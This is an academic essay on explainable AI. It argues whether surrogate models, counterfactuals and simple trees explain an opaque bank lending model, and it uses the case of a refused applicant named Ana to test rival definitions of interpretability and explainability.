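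Under the answers assumed earlier, the bank's model would still refuse Ana if she cut her debts to 39%, but would approve her if she had missed no payments. The second answer is a correct counterfactual explanation and addresses the contrast she cares about, but it doesn't help her much because she can't undo the missed payments. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual covers only one alternative, which may not be the one that interests the person asking.

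Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, repeat the general complaint six years later. They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, or internal picture of how something works, and they say this fit depends on the recipient's goal and circumstances. Most of their examples are about credit. A lender might send a rejected applicant a SHAP list of the 100 most important factors when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. The applicant may also think the list explains why they are not credit-worthy, when it only explains why the model denied them credit. A model can predict well from factors that don't cause anyone to default.

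Martens and colleagues find faults in counterfactuals too. A bank that tells applicants they would have been approved with an income above $3,000 reveals its threshold. A bank can also choose a convenient counterfactual. It might tell a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, and not mention that the model would have approved her if she were a man. A printed surrogate has the advantage of giving the bank less freedom to tailor its explanation to each applicant.

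### "Why is that car red?"

Besold and Uckelman (2018) give more attention to the philosophical part of the case in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They reject the idea that explanation is a fixed relation between two facts, independent of who is asking. Their example is the question "Why is that car red?" One could answer that it reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, or that the dealer had only red cars left.

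All of these may be true, and each could be a reason why the car is red. The wavelengths would suit a physics lesson. Police looking for a blue car with the same number plate would want to hear about the paint. Besold and Uckelman say that a reason becomes an explanation only in a context, which includes what the person asking already knows and how they want to use the answer.

They set three conditions for what they call a practical explanation:

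- It must be relevant to the purpose of the question.
- It must give the hearer the power to act in a more informed way.
- It must be at least approximately true, though it need not be strictly true.

The bank's tree is relevant if Ana wants to know how to get a loan. It also seems to give her a way to act, by paying down her debts. But if the original model would still refuse her after she paid them down, the tree has misled her, and it is hard to call her better informed. How well a surrogate helps people act therefore depends on how closely it matches the original model in their own cases.

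Besold and Uckelman leave open how close to the truth an explanation has to be, which is the question that matters most for surrogates. They say that stories about Thor's hammer can satisfy people who ask about thunder and even guide what they do next, but fall well short of the truth. They call these stories bad explanations, although under their own third condition the stories shouldn't count as explanations at all.

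They are more definite about readability, saying that the trees and rules researchers extract from neural networks often still look technical and require considerable expertise. They report no experiment on this. The criticism seems fair for the 128-term formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the stroke models, but rather unfair for a tree with two questions about debts and income.

Under their final list of requirements, an explanation must communicate effectively with its user, be accurate and truthful enough, and satisfy the user's "epistemic longing", so that the user feels the search is over. The last requirement means that a clear and correct account doesn't count as an explanation if a stubborn or angry applicant remains dissatisfied. It seems better to treat satisfaction as a sign, though not a very reliable one, that an explanation has worked.

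Besold and Uckelman also accept that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's knowledge is private. If so, they can't rule out that Ana will read the tree and understand exactly what she wanted to know. They can only say that the bank has no guarantee that she will.

### Transparent models that nobody can follow

The argument so far has been about surrogates, so Rudin could accept most of it and reply that a bank should make its decisions with the simple model itself, which leaves no gap between surrogate and original. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, extend the argument to such models, whose interpretability is "ante-hoc", meaning designers build it in from the start. They hold that people need a model to be transparent to understand how it works, but that transparency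 alone isn't enough.

They use a formula from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, which Sokol also co-wrote:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

The expression uses mathematical notation, but it can't be calculated. The vertical bar, borrowed from probability theory, means "given". Transparency is information about the model that people can inspect, such as its rules or weights. Context is the situation in which people use the model and the background knowledge they bring to it. Reasoning is whatever a person or an algorithm does with the information in that context, and understanding is supposed to be the result.

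Sokol and Vogt illustrate this with an overgrown decision tree. Suppose the bank decides applications with a tree of 2,000 leaves and publishes it. The tree is completely transparent, since anyone can look up any question in it and see where each answer leads. But people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so nobody could understand how the bank decides by reading the tree from top to bottom.

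An algorithm can repair this with further reasoning. It finds the leaf that contains Ana's application and a neighbouring leaf where the tree approves people, then reports the difference between the two. The result is a one-sentence counterfactual explanation. The algorithm produces it after training, but it is true of the bank's decisions because it comes straight from the model that makes them. If the same algorithm ran on a surrogate, the explanation would be true of the surrogate but might be false of the original model.

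Some transparent models cannot be repaired this way. For example, if the inputs of a short weighted sum are embeddings, neither a person nor an algorithm can do much with the weights.

Rudin's own example of a lender with hundreds of reasons for refusing a loan supports Sokol and Vogt, since someone or something has to pick out the reason that applies to each applicant. This weakens her claim that interpretable models provide their own explanations. It doesn't affect her case against surrogates, because picking out the reason is easy and leaves the explanation true.

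A very short model, though, may leave its reader almost no reasoning to do. If Ana can read the two questions in the bank's tree and see at once which one applies to her, her reading still counts as reasoning under the formula, but it is hardly a separate act of explanation. Sokol and Vogt themselves say that people with the relevant technical and domain knowledge can grasp small trees whole. Lundberg and Lee's claim that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself may therefore be correct for readers who find the model simple.

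### An explanation for some people

Mittelstadt and colleagues leave open the possibility that a surrogate can explain. They say that it can offer more information than an explanation of a single decision, provided that the user understands where it is accurate. Besold and Uckelman's account also leaves this possibility open, since a reason that fails in one context may succeed in another. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a surrogate doesn't explain the system to everyone who receives it.

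Even this needs some qualification, because a short tree can answer contrastive questions directly. Ana asks why she was refused rather than approved. Her debts are above 40% of her income, and the only leaf that approves applicants requires debts at or below 40% and an income of at least €2,500. She meets the income condition, so the difference is her debts. This answer cites one cause and leaves out whatever would be the same in both cases, much as Lipton recommends. Ana could work it out in less than a minute, and a bank clerk could read it to her over the phone.

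If the bank made its decisions with the tree, that answer would be correct and little would remain to be explained. With a surrogate, the answer may be false, as it is under the answers assumed earlier. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat two complaints as one, though they need different remedies. The first is that Ana doesn't know the tree's limits. This is a problem only for surrogates, and the bank could reduce it by checking her case against the original model and telling her the result. The second is that it is hard for people to find their own answer in a large model. This affects Rudin's models too, and better fidelity wouldn't help.

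Experts are also an audience. A developer looking for faults may learn more from a surrogate than from a series of one-sentence answers. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, and describe surrogates as useful to experts exploring part of a model while building or debugging it. A bank inspector may ask how the model generally treats people with heavy debts, and a tree is much better suited to that question than a letter about Ana.

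Miller's findings may not apply to the inspector's question. He reviewed everyday explanations of particular events, and even there the evidence that explanations are contrastive is disputed. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he cites, deny that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. They think people who are merely curious often want to know how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer traces the causes without a gap. An inspector asking how a model works may want a similar kind of answer.

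People don't always benefit from brief explanations either. Miller reports an experiment in which researchers gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Those who received explanations that were both correct and complete understood the system most accurately, though they had to put in more effort. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. A good one-line answer might leave Ana understanding less of the bank's model than the whole tree would, if the tree were accurate.

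People also do not always explain things as they ought to. In another experiment that Miller describes, participants chose between one disease that accounted for all of a patient's symptoms and several diseases that together did so. Many preferred the single disease even when the researchers had given them figures showing that the combination was more likely. People may too easily accept an explanation that suits their habits. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever does the explaining can choose reasons that discourage people from contesting a decision. They want explanations to be part of a dialogue in which people can argue back, and say that anyone who receives an approximation should also learn its limits.

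The remaining disagreement is partly about words. If an inspector comes to understand the bank's model by studying the tree alone, Lundberg and Lee would say that the tree explained the model. Miller would say that the inspector worked out an explanation from the tree, although he allows that one person can be both the explainer and the listener. Either way, the inspector needs little from the bank beyond the tree, the 70 mismatched cases and permission to query the model. Ana would need somebody to find out and tell her whether her debts or her missed payments led to the refusal.

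## The view that surrogates give understanding the way simplified scientific models do

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared surrogates with scientific models as a warning, but the philosopher Will Fleisher uses the same comparison to defend surrogates. Physicists understand gases through a law that describes no real gas exactly, so a surrogate that misdescribes the original model may still help people understand it. On this view, readers can learn something about how the bank's model behaves from the bank's tree, even if the tree is false in detail.

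### The rationalization objection

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022), the target is a charge that Fleisher calls the rationalization objection. People rationalise when they give a respectable reason for something they did for a different reason. Critics think surrogates supply reasons of this kind for the outputs of opaque models. Fleisher quotes Babic and three co-authors, who wrote in 2021 that such reasons produce only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. He turns the charge into an argument:

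1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
3. If both of these are true of a surrogate, it probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates do not give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps, which Rudin's objection to surrogates also relies on. The bank's tree consists of two questions, whatever the original model does, and its answer differs from the original's for 7% of applicants. He rejects the third step because he thinks much successful science is a counterexample to it.

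On his account, people understand why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. An explanation consists of information about causal patterns, meaning regularities in which changing one thing changes another. To grasp that information, people have to accept it and be able to use it. Merely feeling that they understand is not enough. But understanding comes in degrees. Someone who learns that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands the fires to some extent, though a climate scientist understands them better.

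### What scientists misrepresent on purpose

An idealisation is a deliberate misrepresentation in a scientific model. The usual example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. If someone squeezes the same gas into one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11% higher than the corrected equation does. Physicists know roughly where the simpler law stops working, and they go on using it elsewhere.

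Fleisher's other example departs much further from the facts. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists use a repeated game between two players to explain how this generosity could evolve. In the game, bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect how traits spread. Biologists leave these influences out because they would obscure the effect of returning favours.

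Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisation and finds all of them in LIME, which fits a simple surrogate around a single case. The first is simplification, since people can follow a short weighted sum but not a deep network. He calls the second flagging. When physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, competent readers see that the value is false and infer that the attraction hardly matters. LIME does something similar when it greys out parts of an image. In one case, LIME's picture showed that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background and ignoring the animals. The third benefit is focus, as in the bat model. LIME uses only small changes to a case, which Fleisher thinks are usually what a loan applicant wants to know about.

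If he is right, a surrogate's differences from the original can be part of what makes it useful, and step 3 is false. He concludes that there is no reason in principle to think surrogates offer only ersatz understanding. In practice, however, LIME and SHAP often identify different factors as important, and he allows that successful uses may currently be rare.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a surrogate can't help because it is false, but it doesn't show that a given surrogate is an idealisation rather than a mistake. The bank's tree simplifies by leaving out missed payments. Under the answers assumed earlier, those missed payments decided Ana's case, so the omission doesn't mark an irrelevant factor. The tree also doesn't focus on a real but smaller influence in her case, because the original model would still refuse her if she only cut her debts to 39% of income.

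### Telling an idealisation from a mistake

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that falsehood alone is no objection to a surrogate, but says Fleisher shows only that methods such as LIME aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. Her example of a failed idealisation is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch national health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to remove it.

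Sullivan proposes tests based on an account of idealisation by the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a modeller may distort only what makes no difference to the result. With b for the original model and e for the surrogate, two of her rules are:

- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** if we remove from a case any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, b still gives the same decision.

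A looser version of either rule requires it to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

The bank's tree matches the original model on 930 of 1,000 applications, so it fails the strict map rule but passes the loose version with a threshold of 90%. It fails the elimination rule for Ana because it doesn't use missed payments, and the original model approves her when the analyst removes them from her application. The tree may pass for another applicant, which is why Sullivan says the elimination rule needs checking case by case. She knew of no experiment that did so.

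Her rules also show why the purpose matters. A developer looking for bias across thousands of decisions may be content with what is probably true, but Ana wants the actual reason for one decision.

### Páez on toy surrogate models

The philosopher Andrés Páez agrees that a false model can give understanding, but he doubts that surrogates are idealisations in Fleisher's sense. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, he compares them with toy models, extremely simple models that scientists use to get a basic grasp of something complicated. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places two groups of people on a grid and lets them move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would be content to live as a local minority, the groups tend to end up in separate neighbourhoods. No city works like this, but the model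 shows how mild preferences could produce strong segregation.

Páez uses the term "toy surrogate model" for a global surrogate that non-experts can follow, such as a short decision tree or list of rules. Schelling's grid and a detailed simulation of Chicago both represent housing in the world, whereas the bank's tree represents another model. That model uses correlations that help it predict, whether or not they reflect causes. The tree could therefore match the bank's model very closely and still be a poor guide to who repays loans.

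Many philosophers hold that a model represents its target by resembling it or sharing its structure. Páez thinks a surrogate can't represent the original model this way, since the two may be different kinds of algorithm and use different features. He also says surrogates fit neither of two standard types of idealisation. Galilean idealisations are temporary simplifications, which scientists hope to remove as mathematics and computers improve. Removing all the simplifications from the bank's tree would produce the original model, which nobody could read. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that made a difference, as Strevens requires. Páez says surrogates can't do this because many different surrogates may do equally well, while a factor either made a difference or did not.

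That last argument is weak. Páez supports it with a remark by Letham and colleagues that many good interpretable models usually exist for the same problem, but Letham and colleagues were discussing models trained on data about the world. The bank's model is a fixed object that the analyst can query further. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that extra queries can distinguish between surrogates that match a model equally well on the ordinary ones.

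A related problem is that two of Páez's three main examples were trained directly on data. These are Letham and colleagues' rules for predicting strokes and Jung and colleagues' checklist for helping judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. On a set of 165,000 cases, a checklist with two factors, age and previous failures to appear in court, did about as well as random forests with 64 factors. These models could replace an opaque one, so they are better evidence for Rudin's position than for the value of surrogates. Only the third example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a forest that predicts diabetes risk, imitates another model.

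### Understanding as something people can do

On Páez's own account, a surrogate represents the original model because someone made it for a user to treat that way. The relation therefore involves the surrogate, the original and the user, and the surrogate's value lies in what the user can then do. This account does not depend on the argument about idealisation.

The understanding he has in mind is of a whole system, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Someone who understands the New York subway knows how its parts depend on one another and can use that knowledge to get around. Páez borrows a test from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that people understand something if they can say what would have happened had things been different. For an opaque model, he asks two things of the user:

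- The user must see how the main inputs lead to the outputs.
- The user must be able to connect those inputs and outputs with familiar things in the world.

A patient can see from the diabetes tree that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco affects the predicted risk, and that age also matters but can't be changed. A developer can check the same tree for signs that the forest has learned a pattern that makes no sense.

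Páez counts a surrogate as a toy model only if it approximates the original reasonably well and its interpretability has been tested on users. If understanding is an ability, counting the questions in a tree can't establish that users have it. Bastani and colleagues tested their surrogate on users, but many researchers skip this step. Páez cites a 2021 survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

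On this account, a user study has to test participants on the original model. Suppose Ana reads the bank's tree perfectly and uses it to answer her three earlier questions about lower debts and no missed payments. All three answers are correct for the tree, but only one is correct for the original model. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test, she understands the tree but misunderstands the model.

Páez resists such a strict reading. He thinks understanding does not require truth, partly because many statements about what would have happened are impossible to check. That is a fair point about evolution or history, but the bank can check Ana's answers in seconds by running the model. A surrogate can give her understanding even if it is quite wrong about how the original computes its answers, provided it correctly answers the what-if questions she cares about.

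### Dropping the word "explanation"

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes the term "understandable AI" in place of "explainable AI" (XAI). Most philosophical theories of scientific explanation require an explanation to be true, and no surrogate is strictly true of the original model.

Páez is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that several established theories of explanation apply to neural networks without modification. One is Carl Hempel's, in which scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances. For a network that classifies images, the laws would be a complete list of its weights and connections, and the circumstances would be the image. Páez objects that a list of one network's weights consists of particular facts, not general laws, which seems right. He also says that nobody can verify the weights, but this is wrong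 because a developer who has the file can read every number in it, even if the numbers mean little.

Under his proposal, any method that gives its users understanding is welcome, and it hardly matters whether the result is called an explanation. A surrogate only needs to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and how true that is depends on the context. The proposal would settle the verbal part of the dispute over whether an inspector who learns from the tree alone has received an explanation or worked one out. It would not help with Ana's complaint, because a tree that gives wrong answers about her own case isn't true enough for her, whatever it is called.

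Páez and Fleisher also disagree about which methods give understanding. Fleisher's main example is LIME, which explains one decision at a time. Páez thinks such methods, including counterfactual explanations, can't give understanding by themselves. People learn from them how to change an output but not why it changes, so he thinks people need a picture of the whole model first. He has some evidence for this from user experiments. In Ana's case, though, the statement that the model would have approved her if she had missed no payments is true and informative, and the bank's picture of the whole model has misled her.

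### Readers who don't know what the model leaves out

Scientists usually know which idealisations they have made. Sullivan says the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where it departs from the truth, whereas many people who receive a surrogate know little about machine learning. This is an especially serious problem for Fleisher's idea of flagging, which relies on a competent reader noticing that a value is false. Ana, for example, can't tell whether the analyst's algorithm left missed payments out of the tree because they made no difference or because the tree had room for only two questions.

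Lay people can use some idealisations without knowing exactly what they distort. Sullivan mentions the map of the London Underground, which distorts the layout of the tunnels. Most passengers couldn't say where the distortions are, but this rarely matters because they use the map to find out where to change trains. The map is unreliable for deciding whether to walk instead. Similarly, Ana may not need to know everything the tree distorts, but she does need to know whether it is reliable for her question, and someone at the bank has to tell her. Fleisher may not object, since he writes in his conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* that the right idealisations depend on the audience.

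A short tree may also leave people feeling that they understand the model when they don't. Neither Fleisher nor Páez counts this feeling as understanding, and Páez's tests could distinguish the two if someone runs them. Sullivan would also have researchers ask users what they think the explanation is for and where it stops applying.

Sullivan considers a remedy in which several imperfect models are used together, as chemists do with two incompatible theories of chemical bonds. An inspector could compare the tree with LIME, SHAP and some counterfactuals, and examine the cases where they disagree. She doubts that this would suit ordinary users, because conflicting accounts may confuse them.

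### The demand for tests

Fleisher anticipates the worry that a surrogate might be only a plausible story, and replies that people should judge it as they judge scientific models, by its predictions and its fit with the evidence. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, require an explanation to make predictions that could turn out wrong before it counts as scientific. They are mainly concerned with scientists who use explanation methods to learn about the world, for instance about tumours from a model that recognises them in images.

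Their example is scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed because people had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or switched to West Indian limes. They didn't know why this mattered until chemists identified vitamin C. "Lemons cure scurvy" fitted the early evidence well, much as a surrogate may fit past cases, but sailors couldn't use it to predict when the cure would fail.

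Boge and Mosig want tests that separate rival explanations. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E, which, leaving out the background evidence, is

power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The measure runs from 1, when H explains E perfectly, to −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

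Suppose an inspector thinks the bank's model is equally likely to have refused Ana for her debts or for her missed payments. The inspector reruns her application with the same debts but no missed payments. If the debts were responsible, the model should refuse her again with, say, 95% probability, and if the missed payments were responsible, it should approve her with the same probability. The model approves her, which raises the probability that missed payments were responsible from 0.5 to 0.95. Another refusal would have lowered it to 0.05. The missed-payments hypothesis therefore scores (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the debt hypothesis scores −0.9.

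*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter standard, taken from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science on which a good theory must fit everything observed so far. A surrogate must therefore match the original model on every recorded case. The bank's tree, with its 70 mismatches, would fail. The ideal gas law would also fail once someone had measured carbon dioxide under high pressure, which suggests that the standard is too strict as a condition for understanding. It may suit an inspector who wants every known exception explained.

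Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a faithful surrogate of a reliable model yields only candidate hypotheses about the world, which need outside support. Even if a perfect surrogate showed that the bank's model penalises debt, and the model predicted defaults well, debt might not cause people to default.

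Oh and Jin allow that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can together give scientists a weak objectual understanding of the phenomenon they study. They deny that the two can give explanatory understanding, which on a strict view requires knowing how the phenomenon actually comes about, not just how it might. Ana's question is easier to settle because it is about the bank's model, not the world. The inspector changes one input, holds the rest fixed and gets a different decision. On Fleisher's account of causes, that is enough to show that the missed payments made the difference, even if nobody finds out how the model processed them.

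## How interpretable systems differ from explainable ones

Part of the disagreement so far is about words. Lundberg and Lee would call the bank's tree an explanation, Miller would call it material for one, and Páez would rather drop the word. But everyone in the debate could accept that Ana can follow the tree from the first question to the last and still doesn't know why the bank's model refused her. Letting people follow its steps and showing them why a decision was made are two different properties of a system, and it can have either one without the other. Many researchers use "interpretable" for something close to the first and "explainable" for something close to the second, although the US standards agency does nearly the reverse.

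### Four classes of system

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched ten years of conference papers for the words that appeared near "explain". In papers on neural networks these included "methods" and "algorithms", and in papers on language they included "features" and "examples". Doran and his co-authors took this as a sign that some researchers want to know how a system works, while others want to relate a particular output to its input. They then proposed four classes:

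- An opaque system gives its user no view of how inputs lead to outputs. Its owner may keep the workings secret, or inspecting them may reveal nothing useful.
- An interpretable system lets a user study and understand the mathematics that leads from inputs to outputs. The user needs some technical knowledge to do so.
- A comprehensible system puts out symbols with each result, usually words or pictures, that help the user connect the result with the input. A program that labels a photograph "factory" might also list the objects it recognised. Its inner workings can remain opaque.
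- A truly explainable system also does the reasoning, and delivers a finished explanation that nobody has to piece together.

Doran and colleagues list decision trees among the interpretable models, so the bank's tree is interpretable. The bank's original model remains opaque even after the analyst fits a tree to it. If the bank printed the relevant rule from the tree on every refusal letter, the model and the tree together would resemble a comprehensible system. Ana would get words she could connect with her application, but she still couldn't see how the model itself works.

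Neither arrangement is truly explainable. Interpretable and comprehensible models, in their words, "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". Their main reason is that people with different background knowledge can draw different explanations from the same model. An inspector might see the tree's first question as a sensible limit on borrowing, while a developer might suspect that debt is a proxy for something else.

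They also say that rules show how a system reaches a decision but not why. This is less convincing, because "why" can refer to the reason for a decision or the reason for the rule behind it. If the bank made its decisions with the tree, Ana's debts would be the reason it refused her. The tree doesn't show why the bank draws the line at 40%, but a loan officer who applied the same rule might not know either.

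The class of truly explainable systems also has a weakness. Doran and colleagues want an automated reasoner to combine a model's symbols with stored knowledge about the subject, but they set no test of whether the reasoner's conclusions are true of the model. A current language model can write Ana a fluent line of reasoning without human help, and such accounts often don't match the model's actual computation.

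Their example suggests that a system's class depends on its audience. A doctor tells a patient which test results point to a diagnosis, and gives a colleague the technical steps that lead from the symptoms and results to it. In their terms, the doctor is comprehensible to the patient and interpretable to the colleague. A definition of "explainable" therefore needs to specify the audience.

### Explanations for an audience

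Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, put the audience into the definition itself. They offer three definitions, in which X is the explanandum, the particular matter that someone wants to understand, and G is the audience:

1. Explanation: a representation E of some information I explains X to G if and only if any representative member of G who processes E comes to understand X as a result.
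2. Explainable system: a system S is explainable to G with respect to X, by a means M, if and only if M can produce an E that explains X to G.
3. Self-explainable system: S is self-explainable to G with respect to X if and only if S can itself serve as the means M.

A car's navigation system illustrates the difference between information and its representation. The system is supposed to find the fastest way home, but it sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The driver wonders why. The system has received a traffic message about an accident on that stretch of road. An engineer could find the message in the system's log, but the average driver could not. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would give drivers the same information in a form that explains the detour to them.

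Bohlender and Köhl use "information" in a strict sense that rules out false information. A representation carries information about something if it would have been different had that thing been different. A road map carries information about which streets connect, because the map would be different if the streets connected differently. The colour of the lines may carry none, since the designer could have chosen any colour.

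The same test works on the bank's tree. If the original model had approved people with heavy debts, the analyst would have got a different tree, so the tree carries information about whom the model tends to refuse. But if heavy debts and missed payments nearly always go together in the bank's records, the tree carries no information about which of the two the model relied on. Better wording or a clearer diagram would help someone like the driver, who has the information but can't read it, but it would not help Ana, because the information she needs isn't in the tree.

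The means M can be another program, the system itself or a human expert. A car's manual also fits the definition, as an explanation that engineers wrote in advance. M has to be able to produce the explanation, so one that exists only in theory doesn't count. But M doesn't have to produce it when someone asks, so a bank that could explain why Ana was refused but won't do so still has an explainable system. Bohlender and Köhl leave that gap for later work.

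A representative member of the audience has the audience's typical knowledge and abilities. The symbol still explains the detour to drivers in general even if one driver has never learned to read maps. This definition is reasonable, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever describes the audience. If the bank defines its audience as "customers who are used to decision trees", its task becomes much easier, but Ana may not be one of those customers.

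### Context, goal and correctness

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions that other researchers have added to these. In one, Chazette and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of X in a context C, which includes how much time the person has. In one of the paper's imagined cases, an ambulance driver approaching a junction he can't see clearly asks a traffic management system how to get through. The system draws a route on his navigation screen and sends live pictures of the junction, which suits someone who has to decide within seconds.

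"Contributes to" is also weaker than "makes understand". A letter that takes Ana halfway to understanding why she was refused is an explanation under Chazette and colleagues' definition, but not under Bohlender and Köhl's. The weaker wording is closer to how people talk, since understanding often takes several exchanges.

Leue and colleagues keep the context and the weaker wording, and add a goal, such as a customer's satisfaction or trust. Their definition still requires a contribution to the customer's understanding, so a letter that only calmed Ana down would not qualify, even if the bank's goal were to stop her from complaining.

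They also separate the system that explains from the system that someone wants explained. In their example, Bob tries to order coffee from a smart machine, fails several times and gives up. Later an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is explaining something that happened in the coffee machine, at another time and place. A system is self-explainable only if it is both the system that explains and the system being explained. They call the app's message "post-hoc" because it comes after the event, whereas most writers on machine learning use that term for explanations produced after a model is trained.

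Under their stricter final version, the information must be "provably correct", meaning someone can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and its contribution to understanding must be measurable. Engineers may be able to meet this standard for a coffee machine, because they can write down every state it can be in. The standard is much harder to meet for a large neural network, or for a secret model that an analyst can only query. The bank's tree fails the standard as a description of the original model because of the 70 mismatches. The more cautious statement that the two agreed on 930 of 1,000 test applications would pass.

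Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation doesn't strictly have to be correct, but they include correctness in their definition because explanations based on false information are undesirable. That is a good reason to require correct explanations but a doubtful one for changing the definition, because people who receive a wrong explanation would then have no ordinary word for it.

### What the tree explains to a developer and to Ana

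Suppose a developer at the bank has the tree, the fidelity figure and the list of 70 mismatched cases, while Ana has only the printed tree. By Bohlender and Köhl's definition, whether the tree explains something to either of them depends on what that person wants to understand.

| Matter to be understood | Does the tree explain it to the developer? | Does the tree explain it to Ana? |
|---|---|---|
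| How the tree sorts applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Which applicants the original model usually refuses | Yes, approximately | Only in part, because she doesn't know where the tree goes wrong |
| Why the original model refused Ana | No | No |

The developer's expertise matters for the question about applicants in general, but not for the question about Ana. A developer who relied on the tree would conclude, as Ana does, that her debts led to the refusal, and under the answers assumed earlier, both would be wrong. The developer would make this mistake despite reading the tree perfectly, so it is separate from the problem that critics of surrogates often stress, which is that lay people can't read them.

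The developer's one advantage is access to the original model. After running the same test as the inspector, the developer can write to Ana that the model would have approved her without the missed payments. If she wanted to know what made the difference between refusal and approval, that sentence tells her. The original model is therefore explainable to Ana on this matter, with the developer as the means M, though it is still opaque in Doran and colleagues' sense. A few queries are enough to answer Ana's question, although Bohlender and Köhl suppose that M will need some kind of deep access to a system's internals.

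Neither interpretability nor explainability guarantees the other. The tree is interpretable but doesn't explain Ana's refusal, and somebody can explain her refusal even though the model is opaque. Interpretability may still make explaining easier, as Sokol and Vogt's formula implies by treating transparency as one ingredient of explainability.

### Two meanings of "self-explanatory"

Ana can read the tree without help and see how it decides, but she wanted to know about a different model.

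A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows how easily interpretable and explainable systems are confused. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe small trees and regressions as "self-interpretable" and say that in such cases "the model itself is the explanation". They also point out that a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, can be used in two ways. A bank can make its decisions with it, or an analyst can use it to approximate an opaque model. The formula might be identical in both cases, but the bank's regression is the explanation of its decisions, while the analyst's is an approximation that may or may not explain the opaque model's decisions.

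Lundberg and Lee's remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself applies to a surrogate only when explaining the surrogate's own decisions. Rudin's objection still stands when the surrogate is used to explain the original model, because the two can agree for different reasons. In Bohlender and Köhl's terms, a surrogate decision tree is self-explainable with respect to its own decisions. For the original model's decisions, the means of producing an explanation is an analyst with a tree-fitting program, and the tree is at most the explanation that analyst produces.

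In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from another system that only observed the results. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have. Ana couldn't tell from her printout whether the bank decides with these rules or fitted them to a different system's decisions. The bank could make this clear by adding a line such as "These rules imitate our system and differ from it in 7% of cases."

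An introspective explanation, one drawn from the system's own decision process, isn't necessarily useful. Sheh and Monteath note that any ordinary program could in principle account for a decision by printing the contents of its memory at every step. The printout would be accurate, but almost nobody could understand it.

The word "self-explainable" can mislead in a similar way. A navigation system that puts the accident symbol on its own map is self-explainable by Bohlender and Köhl's definition, because it produces the explanation itself. But the driver still needs the symbol to understand the detour, so the detour is not self-explanatory.

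### Rival uses of the two words

People who work on explanation disagree about the vocabulary too. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on language software, most in companies and the rest in research. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings, which is close to the division Doran and colleagues found in conference papers. Even people who thought the words interchangeable tended to treat explainability as the broader one. The researchers' definitions varied more than those of the people in industry. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each usage is, but they show that a developer and a customer could agree on an "interpretable" system and expect different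 things.

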